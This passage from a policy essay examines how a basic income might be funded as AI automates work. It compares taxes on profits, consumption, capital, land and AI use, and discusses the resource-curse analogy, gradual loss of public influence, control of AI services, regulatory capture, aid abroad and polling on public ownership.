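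The calculation of monopoly profits has a similar fault. Nayebi assumes that a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 1%, which in his formula makes a monopolist's profit equal to 100% of GDP. With three equal companies, the formula puts profits at a third of GDP, about 55 times what businesses now spend on AI. He is right that a given tax raises more from a concentrated industry, but he does not subtract what recipients would lose to higher prices. In the example above, higher prices cost customers more than the monopolist gained.

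A deeper problem is that, with capital and labour held fixed, Nayebi's equation gives a lower GDP the more capable AI becomes. The more usual approach is to treat better AI as more machines, which does raise GDP. But then capital's share of income falls, because the machines' output becomes cheap and people spend more of their money on what machines can't do. Nayebi gives this effect as his reason for using a different equation.

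Better AI in the same jobs might therefore make a country richer without giving its government more profit to tax. Capital's share of income is much more likely to rise if AI takes over new kinds of work, but Nayebi holds the number of tasks fixed. His "capital income" also includes earnings from ordinary factories and buildings, so even a corrected version would not show that AI companies alone could pay for a basic income.

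His basic equation is still useful without the threshold. Before operating costs, a government would need a third of all capital income to fund the payment today, or 18% if capital's share rose to 60% of GDP. Growth would also help, because if GDP doubled and the payment stayed at $12,000 in today's money, its cost would fall from 11% of GDP to 5.5%.

### Which taxes could raise the money

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) judge possible taxes mainly by what each would discourage. They distinguish the normal return on an investment from economic rent. If investors need a return of 8% to build a data centre and it earns 20%, the other 12% is rent. The data centre is still worth building if a tax takes some of that 12%, but investors won't build it if the tax leaves them with less than 8%.

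In practice, it is hard to separate the return investors require from the profit above it. A developer that earns 20% may have been lucky, and its investors may have accepted the risk only because success would pay that much. One solution is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct its whole investment immediately. At a rate of 30%, the government in effect pays 30% of the cost and takes 30% of the proceeds, so a project worth doing without the tax is still worth doing with it.

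The drawback of using a cash-flow tax to fund a basic income is that the government pays first. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, and it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. With a 30% tax, the government would bear $135 billion of the spending through 2030 in deductions and refunds, with no guarantee of later profits to tax. It would also have to pay refunds to companies that failed, which voters might find hard to accept.

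A higher capital gains tax, which Amodei has suggested, could raise money from companies that are valuable but not yet profitable. If every Anthropic shareholder sold at a valuation of $2 trillion, and almost all of that was gain taxed at the top federal rate of 23.8%, the government would raise about $476 billion. That would pay for less than two months of basic income, and it could happen only once. Shareholders can also put off the tax by not selling, and borrow against their shares if they need money.

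A 50% tax on tokens, applied to all business spending on AI, would raise at most $88 billion a year, or $27 a month for each American adult, even if nobody used AI less and the American government could tax foreign customers too. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only people who use AI for themselves. They would exempt businesses because a tax on something used to make other products discourages companies from adopting it.

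The tax would also have to be a percentage of the price, because a flat charge of $1 per million tokens would raise the input price of GPT-6.2 Astra by an eighth but make GPT-6 Luna's eleven times as high. Customers could still avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

Taxes on robots or chips discourage people from building them, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid them for now. They mention one argument for an early robot tax: it could push inventors towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them. That works only while human work still has enough economic value to make such tools worthwhile. A robot tax also needs a definition of a robot, and companies would soon design machines that fell just outside it.

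Land is the standard example of something a government can tax without reducing the supply. But only about 5% of the world's income goes to the owners of land and other natural resources, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. If the American share is similar, a tax that took all of that income would raise less than half the cost of the basic income.

That leaves consumption, which Korinek and Lockwood favour as labour's share of income falls. They calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace every existing American tax. By the same arithmetic, a tax that raised 11% of GDP would need a rate of about 16.5%:

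*11% of GDP ÷ consumption of about two-thirds of GDP = 16.5%*

That rate is lower than the standard rate of value added tax in most of Europe. But European taxes exempt many purchases, and an American tax with similar exemptions would need a higher rate. An adult who spent about $73,000 a year, not counting the tax, would pay back the whole $12,000. Someone with no other income would pay back about $1,700 through higher prices.

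Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 16.5% consumption tax would be equivalent to a rate of about 14% on each. It would therefore still discourage some work while people have jobs, and a pensioner who had paid income tax on her wages would pay tax again when she spent her savings.

| What the government taxes | What it could raise | How people avoid it | Effect on investment |
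|---|---|---|---|
| Company profits | $452 billion in fiscal 2025, little of it from loss-making AI developers | Moving profits to low-tax countries | Discourages it, unless companies can deduct the full cost at once |
| Capital gains | Large sums after a boom, then much less | Not selling | Lowers the reward for backing a successful start-up |
| AI use | At most $88 billion, from a 50% tax on business spending | Running open-weight models privately | Discourages adoption if businesses pay |
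| Robots and chips | Depends on the definition | Building elsewhere or redesigning the machine | Discourages it directly |
| Consumption | The whole cost, at about 16.5% with no exemptions | Undeclared sales, or doing things at home | Little |
| Land and natural resources | Less than half the cost, even at 100% | Almost impossible | Little, if improvements are exempt |

### The argument over taxing capital

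Rich people pay a consumption tax only when they spend. An AI billionaire who spends a tiny part of his income and reinvests the rest pays very little tax, and his fortune keeps growing. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Imas, see this as the main weakness of relying on consumption taxes in a fully automated economy.

Their essay discusses the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital was only useful with workers to operate it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as capital accumulated, the return on each machine fell and workers became more valuable. If robots could do all the work, adding machines would no longer require more workers. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and those who saved the most and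 had access to the best investments would grow steadily richer than the other owners.

Income and wealth in the United States are already unequal. The Gini scale runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75, and ownership of publicly traded shares more than 0.9. Poorer Americans who own anything mostly own part of a house, which doesn't produce chips or robots.

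Trammell and Patel therefore want a global tax on capital, with higher rates for wealthier people, and call it "essentially the only way" to stop extreme inequality. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, since people seem to care less about the money they leave behind than the money they will spend, and about half of inherited wealth is money that people did not live to use. In a note added after publication, they accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving in such an economy. They still prefer a capital tax because ownership would otherwise keep becoming more concentrated.

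Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. For that to happen, either people would have to be worse than machines at every task, after allowing for cost, or new machines would always have to earn enough to attract investors. The second condition is hard to meet because rapid progress makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and investors want a 3% return on top, a machine must earn 33% of its value a year to be worth buying. Albrecht thinks capital's share could plausibly reach 70% or 80% and stop there.

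He also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers in the meantime. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If the government takes half of all capital income, savers will fund only machines that earn at least 10%. Companies then buy fewer machines, workers produce less, and wages fall until savers earn 5% after tax again. An international agreement would stop savers from moving their money abroad, but not from spending it instead of investing.

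This is a good objection to a heavy capital tax while most people still live on wages, but a weaker one to a basic income, because Albrecht counts the lost wages and not the payment. A worker who lost $3,000 in wages and received $12,000 would be better off. The tax's effect on wages also matters less as fewer people earn them. Slower growth is the more lasting drawback. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth more in their automated economy than it would today, because growth there comes from reinvested capital.

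Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes, but for a later stage of AI development their position is closer to Trammell and Patel's. In that stage, AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, control most capital and reinvest nearly everything. Consumption taxes would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With other plausible assumptions, it is about 11%. At 4%, paying for a $3.24 trillion basic income would take $81 trillion of AI capital.

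In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), the Harvard Business School economist Weinzierl thinks economists worry too much about taxing capital. Most countries already tax dividends and company profits, and he argues that these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that may outweigh the investment they discourage. He is also unsure that anyone could tax AI that was beyond human control. He doubts that a large basic income is the best use of the money and prefers subsidies that make many kinds of work pay.

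### Falling payroll taxes and mobile companies

Any new tax on AI would first have to replace the revenue the government lost from taxes on wages. Federal payroll taxes raised about $1.75 trillion in fiscal 2025, a third of federal revenue. If AI cut taxable wages by 20%, payroll tax revenue would fall by about $350 billion a year, the same amount that Sanders's fund could pay out. The government would also lose income tax on those wages.

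Other taxes would recover some of the tax revenue lost when AI replaces workers. The wages a company saves may become profit for the company or its AI supplier, or lower prices for customers. But payroll tax alone takes about 15 cents of a typical dollar of wages, as much as American companies pay in tax on a dollar of profit by the estimate Nayebi uses, so the income tax on the wages would still be lost. If the saving went to customers as lower prices, the government might collect almost nothing.

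Raising the tax on the remaining wages has a limit, because people work less when they keep less. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a government can collect from wages as a share of GDP:

*maximum revenue ÷ GDP = labour's share ÷ (1 + e × labour's share)*

Here *e* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. If *e* is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when labour's share is 60%, and 18% when it is 20%.

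However, a smaller share of a much larger economy need not mean less money. If GDP tripled while labour's share fell from 60% to 20%, total wages would stay the same, and so would payroll tax revenue at the same rates. A basic income of $12,000 would then cost less than 4% of GDP. Amodei expects this kind of growth and writes, in a passage Hogg quotes, that it "should create the tax base for shared prosperity". The danger is that AI could replace many workers but add little to output.

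Governments would also have to tax the new income before it moved abroad. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make capital easier to move. A factory that needs no skilled workers can be built almost anywhere with electricity. Owners could let their old machines wear out and build the new ones in another country, without shipping any abroad. If investments earn 5% a year and all new investment goes to a low-tax country, it would take around a decade for that country to have twice as much capital. At a return of 100%, it would take less than a year.

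Consumption taxes are harder to escape because they depend on where the customer lives. A company that moves its headquarters or data centres still owes tax on what it sells to people in France. This is a strong practical reason to start with consumption taxes, especially for countries without a leading AI company. A country whose call centres lost their work to an American model would lose wages and payroll taxes, and the profit would go to the United States. It could tax its residents' spending, but many of them would have less to spend.

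## Who would hold the power and whether payments would last

A government that funded a basic income could later stop paying it. People who live on wages can resist bad treatment by refusing to work, and employers and governments have to take that threat seriously. If AI did nearly all the work, a strike would do them almost no harm. People would still have their votes, but votes might not be enough to protect a payment that most of them lived on.

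### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this danger to what economists call the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that taxes wages earns more when its people are healthy, educated and productive, so it has a selfish reason to build schools and run fair courts. A government that gets its money from oil needs only enough workers to get the oil to a port. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to neglect people in the same way.

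They think AI would make the resource curse stronger. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks. AI would not run out, and it could replace those workers. With AI surveillance and cheap armed drones, a government might crush a revolt that would once have forced it to make concessions.

Some oil-rich autocracies still provide for their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each took in slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and one autocrat ruled each country throughout. By 2010 Oman had cut child deaths to 9 per 1,000 births, while in Equatorial Guinea 109 infants per 1,000 still died. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that fear of revolt led rulers like Oman's to build welfare states. People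 whom AI had made powerless could not threaten revolt, so their rulers would lack this reason to provide for them.

Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. According to another study that Drago and Laine cite, most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already strongly democratic did not. Rich democracies may therefore have a better chance than most countries of staying democratic, provided their institutions are still sound when AI starts to replace workers.

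The comparison with oil is weaker on profits. Competition could leave AI developers with almost no profit, too little to fund a government. Workers would be no safer, though, because cheap AI can replace them at least as easily as expensive AI.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, while rich countries got an average of 11.5% from corporate taxes in 2022. In the United States, corporate income tax brought in less than 9% of federal revenue in fiscal 2025. By this measure, the intelligence curse has not begun there, since the government still depends mainly on people who work.

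### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond money. Governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed human officials, workers, soldiers and writers. AI could take over these roles one at a time, and each replacement might look sensible.

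If people lost influence in one area, they would find it harder to keep in others. For example, a company that earned more by replacing its staff could spend more on lobbying, and AI-written news could change what voters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system turned against people and no single breakthrough set it off.

A generous basic income would not prevent this, because people could be comfortable and still have no say in how their society changed. Laine had made a similar point in an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. In a note he added to it, he said he worried less about inequality between people than about society having less reason to care about people at all, while those who already held power became harder to remove.

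*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind, which it says all assume that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because the first mass layoffs would come while most people still had jobs and could strike. They could then demand lasting protection before they lost the power to insist on it. They would be less likely to do so if wages fell slowly, as the American telephone operators' did, because there might be no single event to organise around.

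### What pensioners' benefits show

Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already supports large numbers of people whose work employers don't value highly, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Each rich person keeps paying taxes because a legal system funded by the others' taxes would punish him if he stopped. Trammell and Ho see nothing that makes the collapse of this arrangement inevitable.

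The history of American benefits partly supports the reply. Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975. But in 1996 Congress replaced the main cash benefit for poor families with a grant to the states of about $16.5 billion a year. Congress has never raised the grant for inflation, so it has lost roughly half its value. Both pensioners and poor families include many people without jobs, but pensioners vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day.

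If a few owners of AI paid for everyone else, they would not have that expectation. A 40-year-old nurse who pays for pensions now will collect one later, but the owner of a thousand robots will probably never need a basic income. About two-thirds of American adults now have earnings. If only one-third did, recipients would have more votes but far fewer allies who could strike.

More votes would help as long as elections decided policy, since a party that promised to abolish most voters' income would lose. But elected legislators can let a payment shrink without abolishing it, as Alaska's did with the state's dividend even though nearly all their voters receive it. Inflation could also reduce what a payment buys. If prices rose by 3% a year, a fixed payment of $1,000 would buy only about $550 worth of goods at today's prices after 20 years, so a basic income law would at least need to raise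 the payment automatically as prices rise.

### A ranking by control

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI's gains by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces the income. The table lists their five steps from least to most control, with an obvious way each could fail.

| Scheme | What citizens control | How the income could end |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Donors change their minds |
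| Universal basic income | Votes, which decide taxes and regulation | Legislators cut it, or companies move abroad |
| Public wealth fund | Shares that the state votes for them | Legislators spend the returns on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and the votes attached | Owners sell, or the state seizes the shares |
| Universal basic capital with off switches | Particular machines, which owners can redirect, shut down or destroy | Someone disables the switches or takes the machines |

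A basic income depends on the government's power to tax companies, which can leave the country, whereas shareholders are entitled to dividends wherever a company goes. Off switches for the machines would give people something like workers' power to strike. Trammell and Ho offer the switches mainly as an extreme case and warn that careless use of them on critical infrastructure would carry immense risks.

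People could also use a basic income to buy shares, so Trammell and Ho ask why the state should choose shares for them. One reason is that people might save too little, because they are used to being able to fall back on work. Another is that concentrated ownership could endanger everyone. If only a few people owned drones that could build more drones, they might come to dominate the rest. Each person who owned some capital would therefore help protect others as well as themselves.

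The state may also be able to manage capital more cheaply, and a public fund could give citizens more control than shares of their own. Some investments are open only to large investors, and millions of small shareholders would struggle to agree on how to vote. Suppose citizens hold half of an AI company in personal accounts, and only a third of them vote, while all the other shareholders do. Even if those citizens all vote the same way, they cast a quarter of the votes, whereas a public fund with the same shares would cast half.

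Whoever ran the government would in practice control the fund's votes, so a fund would give citizens more control only if they controlled the state. Personal shares would be harder to seize, but both kinds of ownership need courts that enforce shareholders' rights. Both would protect citizens better against a tight budget than against a government that ignores its courts.

### Who controls the service

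People with a secure income could still lose control over the AI they use. The tenant might ask a chatbot about her health, debts and how to vote, as well as her heating. The table shows who would have power over that service under three kinds of supply.

| | A few private companies | Regulated companies | One state provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut her off? | The company, within its contract | The company, if a regulator or court accepts its reason | The state, though she could appeal |
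| Who can read her conversations? | The company, and the police with legal authority | The same, with stricter limits if the regulator sets them | The state, unless the law keeps other agencies out |
| Who can shape the answers? | The company | The company, and the regulator if its rules cover content | The government of the day, within limits set by courts |
| Whom can she vote out? | Nobody, but she can switch | The regulators, or the politicians who appoint them | The government |

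Private ownership does not guarantee privacy. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. With a state provider, the risk would be that other parts of the same government could obtain conversations. A law could forbid the provider to share them with the police or tax authorities, much as American law protects census answers. But in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C., under a wartime law that had suspended that protection.

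Crude attempts to shape answers are easy to spot. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users would be much slower to notice a slight bias in advice about joining a union. If there were several suppliers, they could at least compare answers.

A single state provider would remove that check. Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, even though private companies run many of them. American courts limit the government's power to censor other people but give it much more freedom over its own speech. A court might treat a state chatbot's answers as government speech.

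Voters could have the most direct influence over regulated companies, because about ten American states elect their utility commissioners. In November 2025, after a campaign about rising electricity bills, Georgia's voters replaced two of the five members of the commission that regulates Georgia Power. Voters could rarely judge an AI provider so clearly in a national election, because they would be choosing a whole government.

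Running an open-weight model on one's own computer avoids most of these problems, regardless of who supplies AI to everyone else. But people who have only a phone would usually have to trust whoever runs the model for them.

### Regulatory capture

Regulation protects users only if the regulator stays independent. Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the industry it is supposed to regulate, and there have been some flagrant cases in electricity. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had paid a man $4.3 million shortly before he became the state's chief utility regulator. In 2023 a jury convicted the former speaker of the Ohio House over a scheme in which the company provided about $60 million in return for a bailout worth more than $1 billion.

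Companies can usually capture a regulator without breaking the law, because regulators depend on them for information and some hope to work for them later. Both problems would probably be worse in AI, because the developer may be the only one who understands a new model, and it can pay staff far more than a public agency can.

Many American states pay a consumer advocate to argue against utilities in price cases, so the regulator hears from someone other than the company. An AI regulator could have a similar office, with the right to see company documents and test models. A ban on officials joining AI companies after they leave, like the five-year one in Senator Sanders's bill, would give them less reason to do those companies favours, but it might also put off people with the right expertise.

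Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that public shareholding could make capture more likely. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They would separate revenue from control, raising the revenue through taxes such as the one Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed on data centres' energy use. For control, they want a public AI model that private companies would have to match to win customers.

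They say that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. But Norway would have earned a great deal from taxing oil even without owning shares, so a government that relied on AI taxes might become just as reluctant to regulate. Their public model is a better safeguard, because people could go back to private suppliers if politicians took control of it, or turn to it if private companies captured the regulator.

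### People outside the countries that own AI

Americans can at least vote on how to share American companies' profits. A Kenyan who loses a call-centre job to an American model can't vote in the United States and no longer does work that an American company needs. Help for people abroad can also end quickly. In 2025 a new American administration closed USAID, the country's main aid agency, in less than six months.

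Paying the world's poorest people would cost much less than a basic income in one rich country. Roughly 800 million people live below the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. Giving each of them $22 a month, about what GiveDirectly paid in Kenya, would cost:

*800 million × $22 × 12 = $211 billion a year*

That is about a fifteenth of the cost of the American basic income. Existing proposals for sharing AI's profits would raise far less. Under the Windfall Clause, a company with profits of $500 billion would give about $4 billion a year, enough for 15 million people. Intelsat for AGI would reserve 10% of the project for countries that gave up frontier training. If the project earned $100 billion a year, that share would bring in $10 billion, or $12.50 for each of the 800 million.

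The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries on how they would want AI's wealth shared. When asked what would help their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people and 9% chose government grants or better services. The project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. Of those surveyed, 56% distrusted their government, and corruption was the most common worry about a fund.

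Nearly two-thirds of respondents said a fund should start in the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused the poverty there. That would favour a payment like the one in the calculation over compensation for lost jobs. The survey reached only people with reliable internet access, and 67% of them were under 35, so it is weak evidence of what the world's poorest people want.

Governments in poorer countries could buy shares in AI companies, but they would depend on the companies' home countries to honor their claims. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Access to the service is also vulnerable. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's newest models. The Netherlands has some bargaining power because the industry needs ASML's machines, but most countries have nothing comparable. They could run open-weight models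 on their own computers, though these would be some months behind the best models and would still need imported chips.

### What the public wants

Support for public ownership depends partly on how pollsters describe it. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults in which 69% of one group supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund "owned by the American public". Support was 64% among other respondents, whose version named Senator Sanders as the proposer. Naming him lowered Republican support from 59% to 48%, but Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* notes that strong support overall rose by three points.

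Government ownership of businesses in general is less popular. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reports that only 23% of voters in August 2025 approved of the federal government taking "a significant ownership stake" in a business. But the questions differ, since Verasight's concerned only AI and named the public, not the government, as the owner. A July 2026 CNBC poll, listed by Opinion Today (2026), also found voters wary of government stakes in companies.

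Neither question was about whether the government should run AI. *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), from People's Policy Project, describes a September poll in which far more Democratic voters supported than opposed "public ownership and operation" of AI. The group favours nationalisation and commissioned the poll, and the result excludes Republicans and independents.

British support for public ownership seems to depend on the utility. ISPreview's *YouGov Find Limited Support for Nationalisation of UK Broadband and Phone* (2026) reports a May 2026 YouGov survey in which 82% wanted water companies in the public sector and 70% wanted energy companies there, but only 38% wanted internet and phone providers there. This may be partly because customers can choose their broadband company but not their water company. If people see AI as more like broadband, calling it a utility may not persuade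 them to support nationalising it.

Regulation has broader support. In February and March 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*. In Verasight's June survey, 81% thought the government should be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk.

People were less sure whom to trust. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, 49% chose the US government and 15% chose AI companies. Only 9% thought companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public. But when people were asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, so most people chose neither. In another Verasight survey, in May, 78.4% felt they had little or no say in how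 companies and governments develop and regulate AI (*How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*).

Most voters support taxing AI companies to fund a basic income, but job creation is more popular, especially when people are asked which to prioritise. Data for Progress found that 59% of voters supported taxing AI companies to fund a universal basic income, while 74% supported taxing them to fund job creation. For *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people in March which approach the government should prioritise to protect Americans from losing jobs to AI. 54% chose "creating good-paying jobs", and 17% chose "providing direct income support", defined as giving people money for their basic needs.

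ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the Blue Rose report a Democratic messaging document because it ends by identifying which messages increase support for Democrats. That is a good reason to distrust questions that set workers' needs against company profits, but a weaker reason to distrust the finding on jobs and income, since the pollster had no obvious reason to make cash look unpopular. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes an earlier Blue Rose survey of 12,000 Americans, in which people also preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income, and more people chose equal ownership of AI and robots by every citizen than any other arrangement.

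A payment can still be popular when people can choose other policies too. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), people could select any of seven policies they wanted from state or federal policymakers. The most popular, selected by 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans.

Most of these polls did not show people the arguments against a policy. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) gave short arguments for and against each of 79 economic policies and offered no "undecided" option. Supporters still outnumbered opponents for 61 of the policies. Help with jobs and training was significantly more popular than income support, new taxes or public ownership.
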